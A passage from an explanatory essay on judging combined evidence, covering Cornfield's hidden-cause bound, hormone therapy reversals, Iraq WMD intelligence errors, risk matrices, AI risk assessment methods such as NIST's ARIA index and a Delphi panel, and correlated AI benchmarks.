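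In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher raised a harder objection, which applied to both kinds of study. He proposed that a gene might make people more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. If so, every comparison of smokers with non-smokers would be biased in the same direction, however carefully researchers ran it. The following year, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link.

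Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. A share s of smokers have X, and a share n of non-smokers. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

[1 + s(R − 1)] / [1 + n(R − 1)].

When X is more common among smokers, this ratio cannot exceed either R or s/n. To produce a ninefold difference, X must raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in nine could have it. The heaviest smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so by the same reasoning at most one non-smoker in 60 could have X.

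A factor that meets both minimum conditions may still fall well short of explaining the observed difference. If X raises the risk tenfold and is present in 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers, the formula gives a ratio of only 9.1 / 1.9, or 4.8. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) derives a stricter bound and applies it to an observed ratio of 10.73. If X were as strongly linked to smoking as to cancer, each link would have to be about 21-fold to explain the whole difference, and nobody could suggest a factor with links nearly that strong.

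Fisher was partly right. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a gene variant, discovered decades later, that affects both smoking and, directly, lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of it multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. A study by Hammond matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers on more than a dozen characteristics and found a ratio of 9.17. Even at the lower end of the margin of error, a gene would have to be five times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain that result.

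A large difference between groups doesn't by itself rule out a hidden cause, as Zhang and Small show with a study of vitamin C. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The treated patients lived about 210 days on average and the others about 50. Allowing for chance, hidden differences between the groups would have had to account for about 100 days of survival to explain the result. But the study had not adjusted for how far the cancer had advanced, and a critic found evidence that doctors had declared the treated patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomised trials later found no effect. Cornfield's calculation shows how strong a hidden cause must be to explain a difference, but researchers must know the subject well enough to judge whether one that strong could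 exist.

Historians of the debate disagree about what defeated Fisher's hypothesis. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the 1959 paper with the "deathblow". *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that time trends were decisive. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, after smoking spread, and a population's genes don't change that fast. The trend was poor evidence by itself, because doctors had also become better at diagnosing the disease. But better diagnosis can't explain why smokers died of lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers in the same years, so a sceptic needed a gene to explain that difference as well as better diagnosis to explain the trend.

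Laboratory evidence had different weaknesses. Tobacco tar produced tumours on the skin of mice, and pathologists found abnormal cells more often in the airways of smokers than of non-smokers. Critics pointed out that results from animals were inconsistent, and mouse skin is a poor model of a human lung. But a gene that made people want to smoke could not explain the tumours in mice.

This was good triangulation by the standards of Lawlor and colleagues, because the methods addressed one question, their likely errors had different sources, and researchers had tested some of those errors directly. The number of studies that agreed mattered less. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) examined how official US committees reached their conclusions in 1964 and 1982. It found that the size of the effect and its fit with other knowledge, such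 as a higher risk for people who smoked more, seemed to count for more than consistency between studies.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause with oestrogen, often combined with a second hormone, a progestin. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors expected other benefits. In 1998 a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, estimated that the risk of coronary heart disease was 30% lower in women taking oestrogen alone, and 34% lower in women taking it with a progestin, than in women who took no hormones. Biological evidence seemed to support this, since heart disease is uncommon in women before menopause, when their bodies still produce plenty of oestrogen, and a trial published in 1995 had found that the hormones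 improved cholesterol levels.

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo and reported results in 2002, after about five years. Women on the hormones developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of the placebo group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63, and had strokes at 1.41 times the rate. The observational studies had given an interval of 0.53 to 0.84 for heart disease with the same combination, which does not overlap the trial's. Such intervals account for chance but not for a bias that the observational studies shared.

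The evidence that hormones do not protect the heart is stronger than the evidence that they harm it. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that a separate part of the trial, which tested oestrogen alone and continued until 2004, found no significant increase in coronary heart disease. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled ten randomised trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events, although oestrogen alone increased the risk of stroke.

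One explanation for the conflict is that women who chose hormone therapy were healthier to begin with. They may have eaten better, exercised more or seen their doctors more often. A ratio of 0.66 for users means non-users had about 1.5 times their risk. By Cornfield's reasoning, a hidden factor could produce that difference if it was 2.4 times as common among non-users and multiplied the risk of heart disease by 2.4. The equivalent figure for smoking was 21. Several ordinary differences in health and income could together have had this much influence. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* draws the same contrast between the two cases and concludes that even a weak hidden factor could have explained the apparent benefit of hormones.

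The observational studies may also have compared the wrong groups. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* explains that they compared periods when women were taking hormones with periods when women were not, while the trial compared women who started hormones with women who didn't. This difference matters if the danger is greatest soon after women start treatment. Suppose hormones trigger heart attacks in a few susceptible women within a year. A study that enrols women who have already taken them for five years will include few of those who were harmed, and the rest will look well protected. Both the Women's Health Initiative and another large trial found more cardiovascular events in the first year of treatment.

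A third explanation is that both sets of results were right. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, when many already had some heart disease, while women outside the trial usually start when their symptoms begin. Later analyses of the younger women in the trial suggested that their risks might differ. *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* argues that oestrogen does protect the heart if treatment starts early enough. If so, the trial and the observational studies mostly measured the effects of starting at different times. But Lawlor and colleagues note that nobody raised this hypothesis until the trials had reported, and it relies partly on subgroups that researchers examined afterwards. It could be true, but the trial's overall result doesn't test it.

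These explanations can all be true at once, and the dispute about timing continues. But the general claim that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease after menopause failed. An epidemiologist who applied the rules in 1998 would have had good reason to doubt it, because women who took hormones tended to be healthier already, which would have made hormones look better in nearly every observational study. The cholesterol results came from a randomised trial, which avoided this bias, but they did not show that hormones prevent heart disease, since a drug can improve cholesterol and still cause blood clots.

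*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* mentions two similar reversals. Antioxidants for preventing cancer and B vitamins for preventing heart disease both looked beneficial until trials tested them. It also cites reviews in which observational studies and trials generally agreed, so a doctor would be wrong to ignore observational evidence altogether.

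### Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Much of this confidence came from the claim that Iraq was making them in mobile factories. The estimate attributed this claim to "multiple sensitive sources". After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of mobile factories and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

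The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that four people had described the mobile factories, but one of them had supplied nearly all the information.

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer | About 100 | The CIA withdrew the reports as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Took back the story in October 2003 |
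| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning in May 2002 that the source was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | 1 | A foreign service refused to identify the person who supplied the information |

The Iraqi National Congress source still appeared in the October estimate, because the agency that issued the warning had not withdrawn the original report.

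The mistake here was to count one source many times. Suppose, for illustration, that a defector's report is three times as probable if the factories exist as if they don't. Reports from four independent defectors would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. A hundred reports from one defector would have a combined ratio of little more than 3, because someone who has made up a story can keep repeating it. At the time, analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether a series came from one person or several. The Commission also found that the president's daily briefings gave an impression of mounting evidence even when the reports all came from the same source.

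CIA analysts did try to check Curveball's story. They found it detailed and technically sound, American contractors confirmed that the design would work, and other intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings were where he said. A CIA operations officer objected that this showed only that he had been to those places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources. She had a point, because a chemical engineer could describe a workable factory whether or not Iraq had built one. The likelihood ratio of these checks was therefore close to 1.

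Satellite images were a more independent test, and they contradicted him by showing a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. Analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They explained failed searches for the factories in a similar way. A CIA memorandum stated that years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Finding the factories would have been evidence that they existed, so by the rules of probability, failing to find them must count at least slightly against their existence, even if Iraq was good at hiding things.

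The error also spread to other judgements through what the Commission calls "layering", in which analysts build one assessment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Analysts of chemical weapons had been coming to think that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have seen two separate judgements that seemed to support each other, although much of the confidence in the chemical judgement came from the biological one.

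The CIA and the Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but for incompatible reasons. The CIA based its conclusion on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes that could serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium, and its position was that it wouldn't have reached that conclusion without them. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise in centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for rockets but that Iraq's other activities showed a revived programme. Each agency therefore rejected something the other's case depended on, but the estimate listed both among the agencies that agreed.

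The CIA was also more confident because Army specialists in conventional weapons said that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The specialists didn't know the specifications of the Iraqi rocket in question or of the Italian one it was based on, though theirs had looked like an independent opinion from the right experts. The tubes in fact had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

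Agreement among allied governments was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their intelligence services had shared reports without identifying the sources. The Commission warns that services can then unknowingly confirm one another with the same information. Sharing reports could also spread a forgery. A foreign service gave the CIA three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, and these turned out to be based on forged documents. One report referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it examined the documents, but the CIA did not check them for months after they became available.

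Under the triangulation rules, analysts would have started by asking how each source was likely to be wrong. Asylum seekers have a reason to offer dramatic information, and one CIA officer observed that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement. Several such sources would tend to err in the same direction. Analysts therefore needed evidence that a defector's fabrications could not affect, such as images of the trailers or samples from a site. They also needed to ask separately whether Iraq could build mobile factories and whether it had built them.

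The Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and before 1991 it had hidden much of its nuclear programme, which the agencies had underestimated. The Commission criticised analysts for letting this suspicion become an assumption and then demanding proof that the weapons did not exist. Because most analysts began from the same assumption, asking more of them produced more agreement but little more evidence.

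Political pressure could have been another common influence. The Commission found no sign that pressure had changed any judgement, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that it had. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, objected that the Commission had examined only the intelligence agencies, and that nobody could say how much the White House had contributed to the failure without investigating the White House too.

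## Risk matrices and composite scores

AI risk assessors can hide disagreements when they turn mixed evidence into one rating or number, using a risk matrix or a composite score of many measurements. The 2002 estimate on Iraq similarly hid the conflict between the CIA's and the Department of Energy's reasons for suspecting a nuclear programme.

### How a matrix turns evidence into a rating

The assessor first chooses the bands. The small matrix below has one cut-off for likelihood, at 10 percent a year, and one for harm, at $1 million.

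| | Harm up to $1 million | Harm over $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over 10% | Medium | High |
| Likelihood up to 10% | Low | Medium |

In a risk matrix, the assessor places each risk in a likelihood band and a harm band, which together determine its rating. Suppose incident records and an uplift study together suggest a 4 percent chance of a serious hospital attack next year, while an expert panel puts it at 12 percent. Everyone expects the attack to cost about $20 million. If 10 percent is the boundary between two likelihood bands, an assessor who trusts the records more might rate the risk "medium", while one who trusts the experts more would rate it "high". A reader who sees only the rating doesn't learn that there were two estimates.

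Most assessments cover many risks, so the last step is to combine their ratings. The assessor can report the highest rating or count the risks at each rating, but can't add the ratings up. For example, ten risks that each carry a 9 percent chance of losing $900,000 are all rated "low", although their combined expected loss (probability times amount) is $810,000. A single risk can be rated "high" with an expected loss of little more than $100,000.

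### Cox's criticism

Organisations use risk matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but Cox noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox also showed mathematically that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

A 9 percent chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $9 million, about 74 times the $121,000 expected loss from an 11 percent chance of losing $1.1 million. Yet the matrix above rates the first risk "medium" because its likelihood is just under the cut-off, and the second "high" because its likelihood and loss are both just over their cut-offs. The ratings don't reflect how far a risk lies from a cut-off, and both losses fall in the same band. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix reverses the order of two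 fuel-leak hazards.

Such errors are most common when the more likely risks are less severe. Take a 2 percent chance of losing $50 million, an 8 percent chance of losing $5 million and a 12 percent chance of losing $1.5 million. The expected losses are $1 million, $400,000 and $180,000. The matrix rates the third risk "high" and the other two "medium", so it ranks the smallest expected loss above both larger ones. Ranking each pair by coin toss would be right half the time on average. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's paper, notes that this pattern is quite common because many situations involve frequent small losses and rare large ones.

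Matrices also have poor resolution. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. In the small matrix, a "medium" risk can be larger than a "high" one or smaller than a "low" one. Only comparisons between "high" and "low" are always right, because every "high" risk has an expected loss above $100,000 and every "low" risk has an expected loss of $100,000 or less. If risks were spread evenly over the four cells, only one pair in eight would consist of a "high" risk and a "low" one.

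Cox proposed, as a minimum standard for matrices, that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The small matrix meets this standard. However, the standard prevents any risk in the lowest likelihood band from having the top rating, because that band includes risks with a probability close to zero. An AI catastrophe could easily fall in that band, and it could then never get a "high" rating, however many people it might kill.

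The inputs can be ambiguous too. If an attack on a hospital has a 90% chance of costing $500,000 and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, its most likely cost is in the lower harm band, but its average cost, $5.45 million, is in the upper one. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same attack differently. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and with "careful explanations of embedded judgments".

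### Whether coarse bands suit thin data

One defence of bands is that a precise probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, to make estimates for new or very rare events, because there are no historical records to calculate exact figures from.

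Bands of this kind also limit the errors that Cox described. Suppose each band for likelihood and harm covers a factor of ten, and the assessor numbers the bands upwards and adds the two numbers for each risk. Two risks with the same total can differ almost 100-fold in expected loss. A risk whose total is one point higher can still be up to ten times smaller, but a risk whose total is two points higher is always larger. These bounds hold only if every band has an upper and a lower limit. A top band for "more than a million deaths" has no upper limit, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

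Thin data are not a good reason to use a matrix, because an assessor can be just as open about uncertainty with a range. "Between 4 and 12 percent" is no more precise than the evidence, and the assessor doesn't have to choose between two categories that meet at 10 percent. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against matrices even in an emergency. It recommends instead a very simple calculation with only the most important numbers, or an informal review by experienced people.

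### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. They work out which sequences of failures could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Unlike a power station, with its pumps and valves, a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted the method for AI.

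Assessors look for hazards under four headings:

- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of a dangerous field
- affordances, or what its setting allows it to do, such as using other software
- impact domains, or the areas of life where harm could occur

They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society and use reference examples to place the result in a likelihood band and a severity band.

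Theoretical models of how the system might behave supply scenarios for the rating, while tests, inspection of the system's internals and experience with similar systems supply observations. For the risk that an AI system gains access to private data, a model might list the possible routes and a test might show which work. Assessors also use the models to choose what to test, and use the results to correct the models. Finally, they reconcile this evidence with results from other methods, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, and record their assumptions and reasons. A workbook collects the estimates in a report card.

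Wisakanto and colleagues point out that benchmarks, other model evaluations and red-teaming can only set a lower limit on what a system can do, because testers may not have drawn out its full abilities. The three methods may share this flaw, so if none of them finds a hacking ability, that is weak evidence that the system lacks it. In this framework a theoretical scenario can still raise the estimate, but the rating then depends more on the assessors' judgement, so the written reasons matter.

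Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for reducing complicated risks to a few coarse categories. Their own method uses coarse bands too, so its main advantages are that the estimates are quantitative and that readers can check how the assessors reached them.

### NIST's composite index

NIST combines three testing methods in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Model testing checks claimed capabilities, red-teaming tries to cause failures, and field testing examines what happens when people use an application normally.

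*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals and plan trips. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold (NIST, 2025). Seven annotators judged 508 conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

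NIST combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Branching Out* and apply it to three of the applications. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk. For each testing method, they scored annotators and users separately by averaging each group's answers to each question and then averaging across questions. They averaged the two scores to get the method's result. Model testing had only annotators, and parts of the field testing used medians instead of averages. The overall score was the highest of the three methods' results.

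| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. The scores measure how well and how reliably an application met the requirements of its task, so a score of 6.30 is not a probability or an amount of harm.

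A different method gave the highest score each time. The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts, even though the red-teamers were trying to make it fail. Greenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary users missed mistakes that the annotators noticed, because the application handles scripted prompts badly, or because the prompts were unlike real requests. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. The meal-planning script had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

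ARIA's three methods also address different questions, so they can't be used for triangulation, and the meal planner's scores may all be accurate. An application can fail on awkward scripted requests and still satisfy most of its users.

Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good result from one method can't cancel a bad result from another. Averaging the three scores would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30 and made its poor result on the scripted prompts harder to see. But taking the highest score also means that agreement between methods has no effect on the index. The meal planner would have scored 6.30 if red-teaming and field testing had both come out at 0, or if both had come out at 6.2. Chance errors also matter more, since the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high.

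The index has one clear advantage over a matrix. Greenberg and colleagues publish it as a tree, so a reader can trace the overall score back to the methods and the individual questions. The pilot scores have no margins of error, but NIST is working on ways to include them.

### A panel ranks 24 risks

A composite figure can also hide disagreement among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

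The experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels ranged from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The following five risks had the highest average severity, assuming that nobody takes extra measures against AI risks.

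| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and at 5 percent or more for all 24. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than other experts, which would push all the estimates upward.

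The ranking has a problem similar to the one in a matrix, because averaging severity treats the five levels as equally far apart, even though "substantial" harm can mean a single death. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of being "negligible" or "catastrophic". The order also depends on the measure used. The experts put the probability of catastrophe from AI systems with misaligned goals at about 17 percent, well above the figure for false information, but misalignment isn't among the top five risks by average severity.

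### Whether convergence is new evidence

Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw the other experts' comments and charts of the group's answers. Saeri and colleagues argue that this lets experts learn from each other's reasoning and clears up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, while anonymity reduces the pressure to conform.

But answers can also converge when nobody has learnt anything about the risk. The five experts in the pooling example put the chance of a hospital attack at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 30 percent, a mean of 10.4. If every expert moves halfway towards the mean after each round of feedback, their estimates after two rounds are about 8, 9, 9, 10 and 15 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 28 points to 7, but the mean is still 10.4 and nobody has offered new evidence.

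Convergence does reflect new evidence if one expert tells the others something they didn't know. Suppose the expert who said 30 percent has seen reports of several recent break-ins and describes them in a comment. The others would then have good reason to raise their estimates, and the panel's mean should improve, but their agreement would still rest on one set of reports. The same caution applies to the IDEA protocol, in which experts also estimate, discuss and estimate again.

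The comments in the Delphi study show that the experts didn't simply follow the group. One expert raised their rating of governments' and regulators' responsibility for unequal performance across groups, arguing that only governments and regulators can set binding standards. Another rejected the majority view that model developers are mainly responsible for security flaws. Most of the comments are arguments, but a few examples can't show how much of the overall change in ratings came from reasons and how much from imitation. To find out, researchers could show some experts only the comments and others only the charts, then compare how much their ratings changed.

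Two details could also make the final answers look more settled than they were. The survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so an expert who didn't reconsider a question would appear to have confirmed their earlier answer. Also, 58 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, agreement would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

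The results also depend on how consensus is defined. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, at least 90 percent of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to equal it. (A supplement to the study gives 50 percent instead of 60.) The panel reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of this gap. When the median is the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have chosen it, which nearly meets the 60 percent requirement.

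### Disagreement behind a single figure

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus rule for severity, and found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The intervals in the results table don't show this disagreement, because they measure uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of opinion. Suppose half of a panel of 120 people put a risk at 2 percent and the other half at 41 percent. The average is 21.5 percent, the same as the study's average for dangerous capabilities, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 25 percent, although no one on the panel gave an estimate in that range.

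A developer would want to know whether the panel was split like this. If everyone had said about 21.5 percent, more discussion would probably change little. But a split panel may disagree about one point, such as whether the model's safeguards will stop a determined attacker, and an experiment on that point could change the estimate a lot.

Similarly, the meal planner's developer cannot tell from the overall score of 6.30 what to fix. The application needs fixing if users are missing mistakes in recipes for people with allergies, but the test needs fixing if the scripted prompts were unrealistic.

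Ratings in words, such as the "very low" some AI companies give a model's risk, contain even less information about the inputs. In the hospital example, the assessor could have written "medium, based on 4 percent from incident records and an uplift study; the expert panel's 12 percent would make it high". Another analyst using the rating in a wider assessment would then know that it depended on which source the assessor trusted.

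## Whether many benchmarks count as many pieces of evidence

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the top score on nineteen benchmarks. Such tables are now common, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An assessor who sees a model improve on twenty benchmarks at once may have little more than one piece of evidence if the benchmarks could all be wrong for the same reason.

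### The effective number of benchmarks

Suppose n benchmarks measure the same improvement, each with an error of the same typical size, and the average correlation between their errors is r. Averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent benchmarks would. That effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If each benchmark's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of benchmarks, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). For twenty benchmarks with r = 0.8, the effective number is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2.

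The effect on an assessor's confidence can be very large. Suppose a new model is either 10 points better than the old one or no better, and each benchmark's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A 10-point rise on one benchmark then has a likelihood ratio of 1.65 in favour of a real improvement. The table gives the ratio for an average rise of 10 points on twenty benchmarks.

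| Average correlation between errors | Effective number of benchmarks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.85 |

If the benchmarks' errors are independent, the twenty results leave an assessor who started at 50 percent almost certain. If the correlation r between any two benchmarks' errors is 0.8, the same assessor ends at 65 percent, compared with 62 percent after a single benchmark.

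Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of independent benchmarks can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 when the error correlation r is 0.8. Five benchmarks with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, which is more than any number of benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 can provide. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits on precision and value can be surprisingly low.

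### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Researchers can't observe r directly, because it is the correlation between errors. They can measure the correlation between scores, but this also reflects real differences in ability between models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

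Using 0.73 as r would give an effective number of 1.3 for twenty benchmarks, but that would treat all the agreement as error. If a share a of the variance in scores comes from a common ability, the correlation between scores is

a + (1 − a)r.

The correlation between two benchmarks' scores is 0.73 if ability accounts for 73 percent of the variance and the errors are independent, but also if ability accounts for only 10 percent and the errors have a correlation of 0.7. The twenty benchmarks count as twenty pieces of evidence in the first case and as 1.4 in the second, although the scores correlate equally in both. Correlation that comes from a common ability doesn't weaken the evidence, as in the example of the newspaper and the radio station.

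Even then, the twenty results are evidence about the ability that the benchmarks all measure, which may not be the one the assessor is asking about. Benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding can show that a model is more capable in general. To conclude that it is also better at breaking into a hospital network, the assessor has to assume that hacking skill rises with general capability, which further general benchmarks would not test.

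### Evidence for a common ability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well a single number per model could explain its scores. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts scores of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 87 or 88 percent for GPT-5.

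The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

A single capability estimate per model explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.81. Ho and colleagues also compared the estimates with a separate measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The estimates, which combine many benchmarks, predicted task length with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore added information, though the task-length measure is itself a test and could share some of the benchmarks' flaws.

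Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on nearly any benchmark, so benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more strongly, as Epoch AI warns. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models released after September 2024. These figures come from only eight and four models respectively, so the decline may be due to chance. Krakauer also points out that models learn from overlapping internet text, which could make scores on different benchmarks rise together even without a common ability.

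The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. Scores on its mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Larger models do better on both tests, which hid the negative correlation in the full set. An assessor comparing a new model with its closest rivals should therefore use correlations among similar models, because correlations across all past models may exaggerate how much the benchmarks agree.

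Sha and Zhao calculated that the leaderboard's six scores carry about as much distinct information as 1.7 unrelated scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a similar check on 54 benchmarks. Its procedure repeatedly selected the benchmark least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 selections, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Both results identify redundant scores, but neither shows whether the redundancy comes from ability or error.

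*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating agreement caused by ability from agreement with other causes. It examined the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions and tried six statistical descriptions of the abilities behind them, including one with a single general ability and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. Under every description, some answers still correlated after ability was accounted for, so some of the agreement must have another cause, such as redundant questions or quirks of scoring. This result doesn't give a value of r for twenty benchmarks, but it is evidence against treating r as zero.

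If there is a common ability, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for it, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In a contingent world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in the scores that it regards as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic's Claude models did well at carrying out tasks on a computer but less well at mathematics and vision, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks. In a deep world, a rise on twenty benchmarks would predict better hacking. In a contingent world, it would predict this only if the developer had also worked on hacking, so a direct test such as Cybench or BountyBench would be much stronger evidence than another general benchmark.

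### Separating what a benchmark measures from how it measures it

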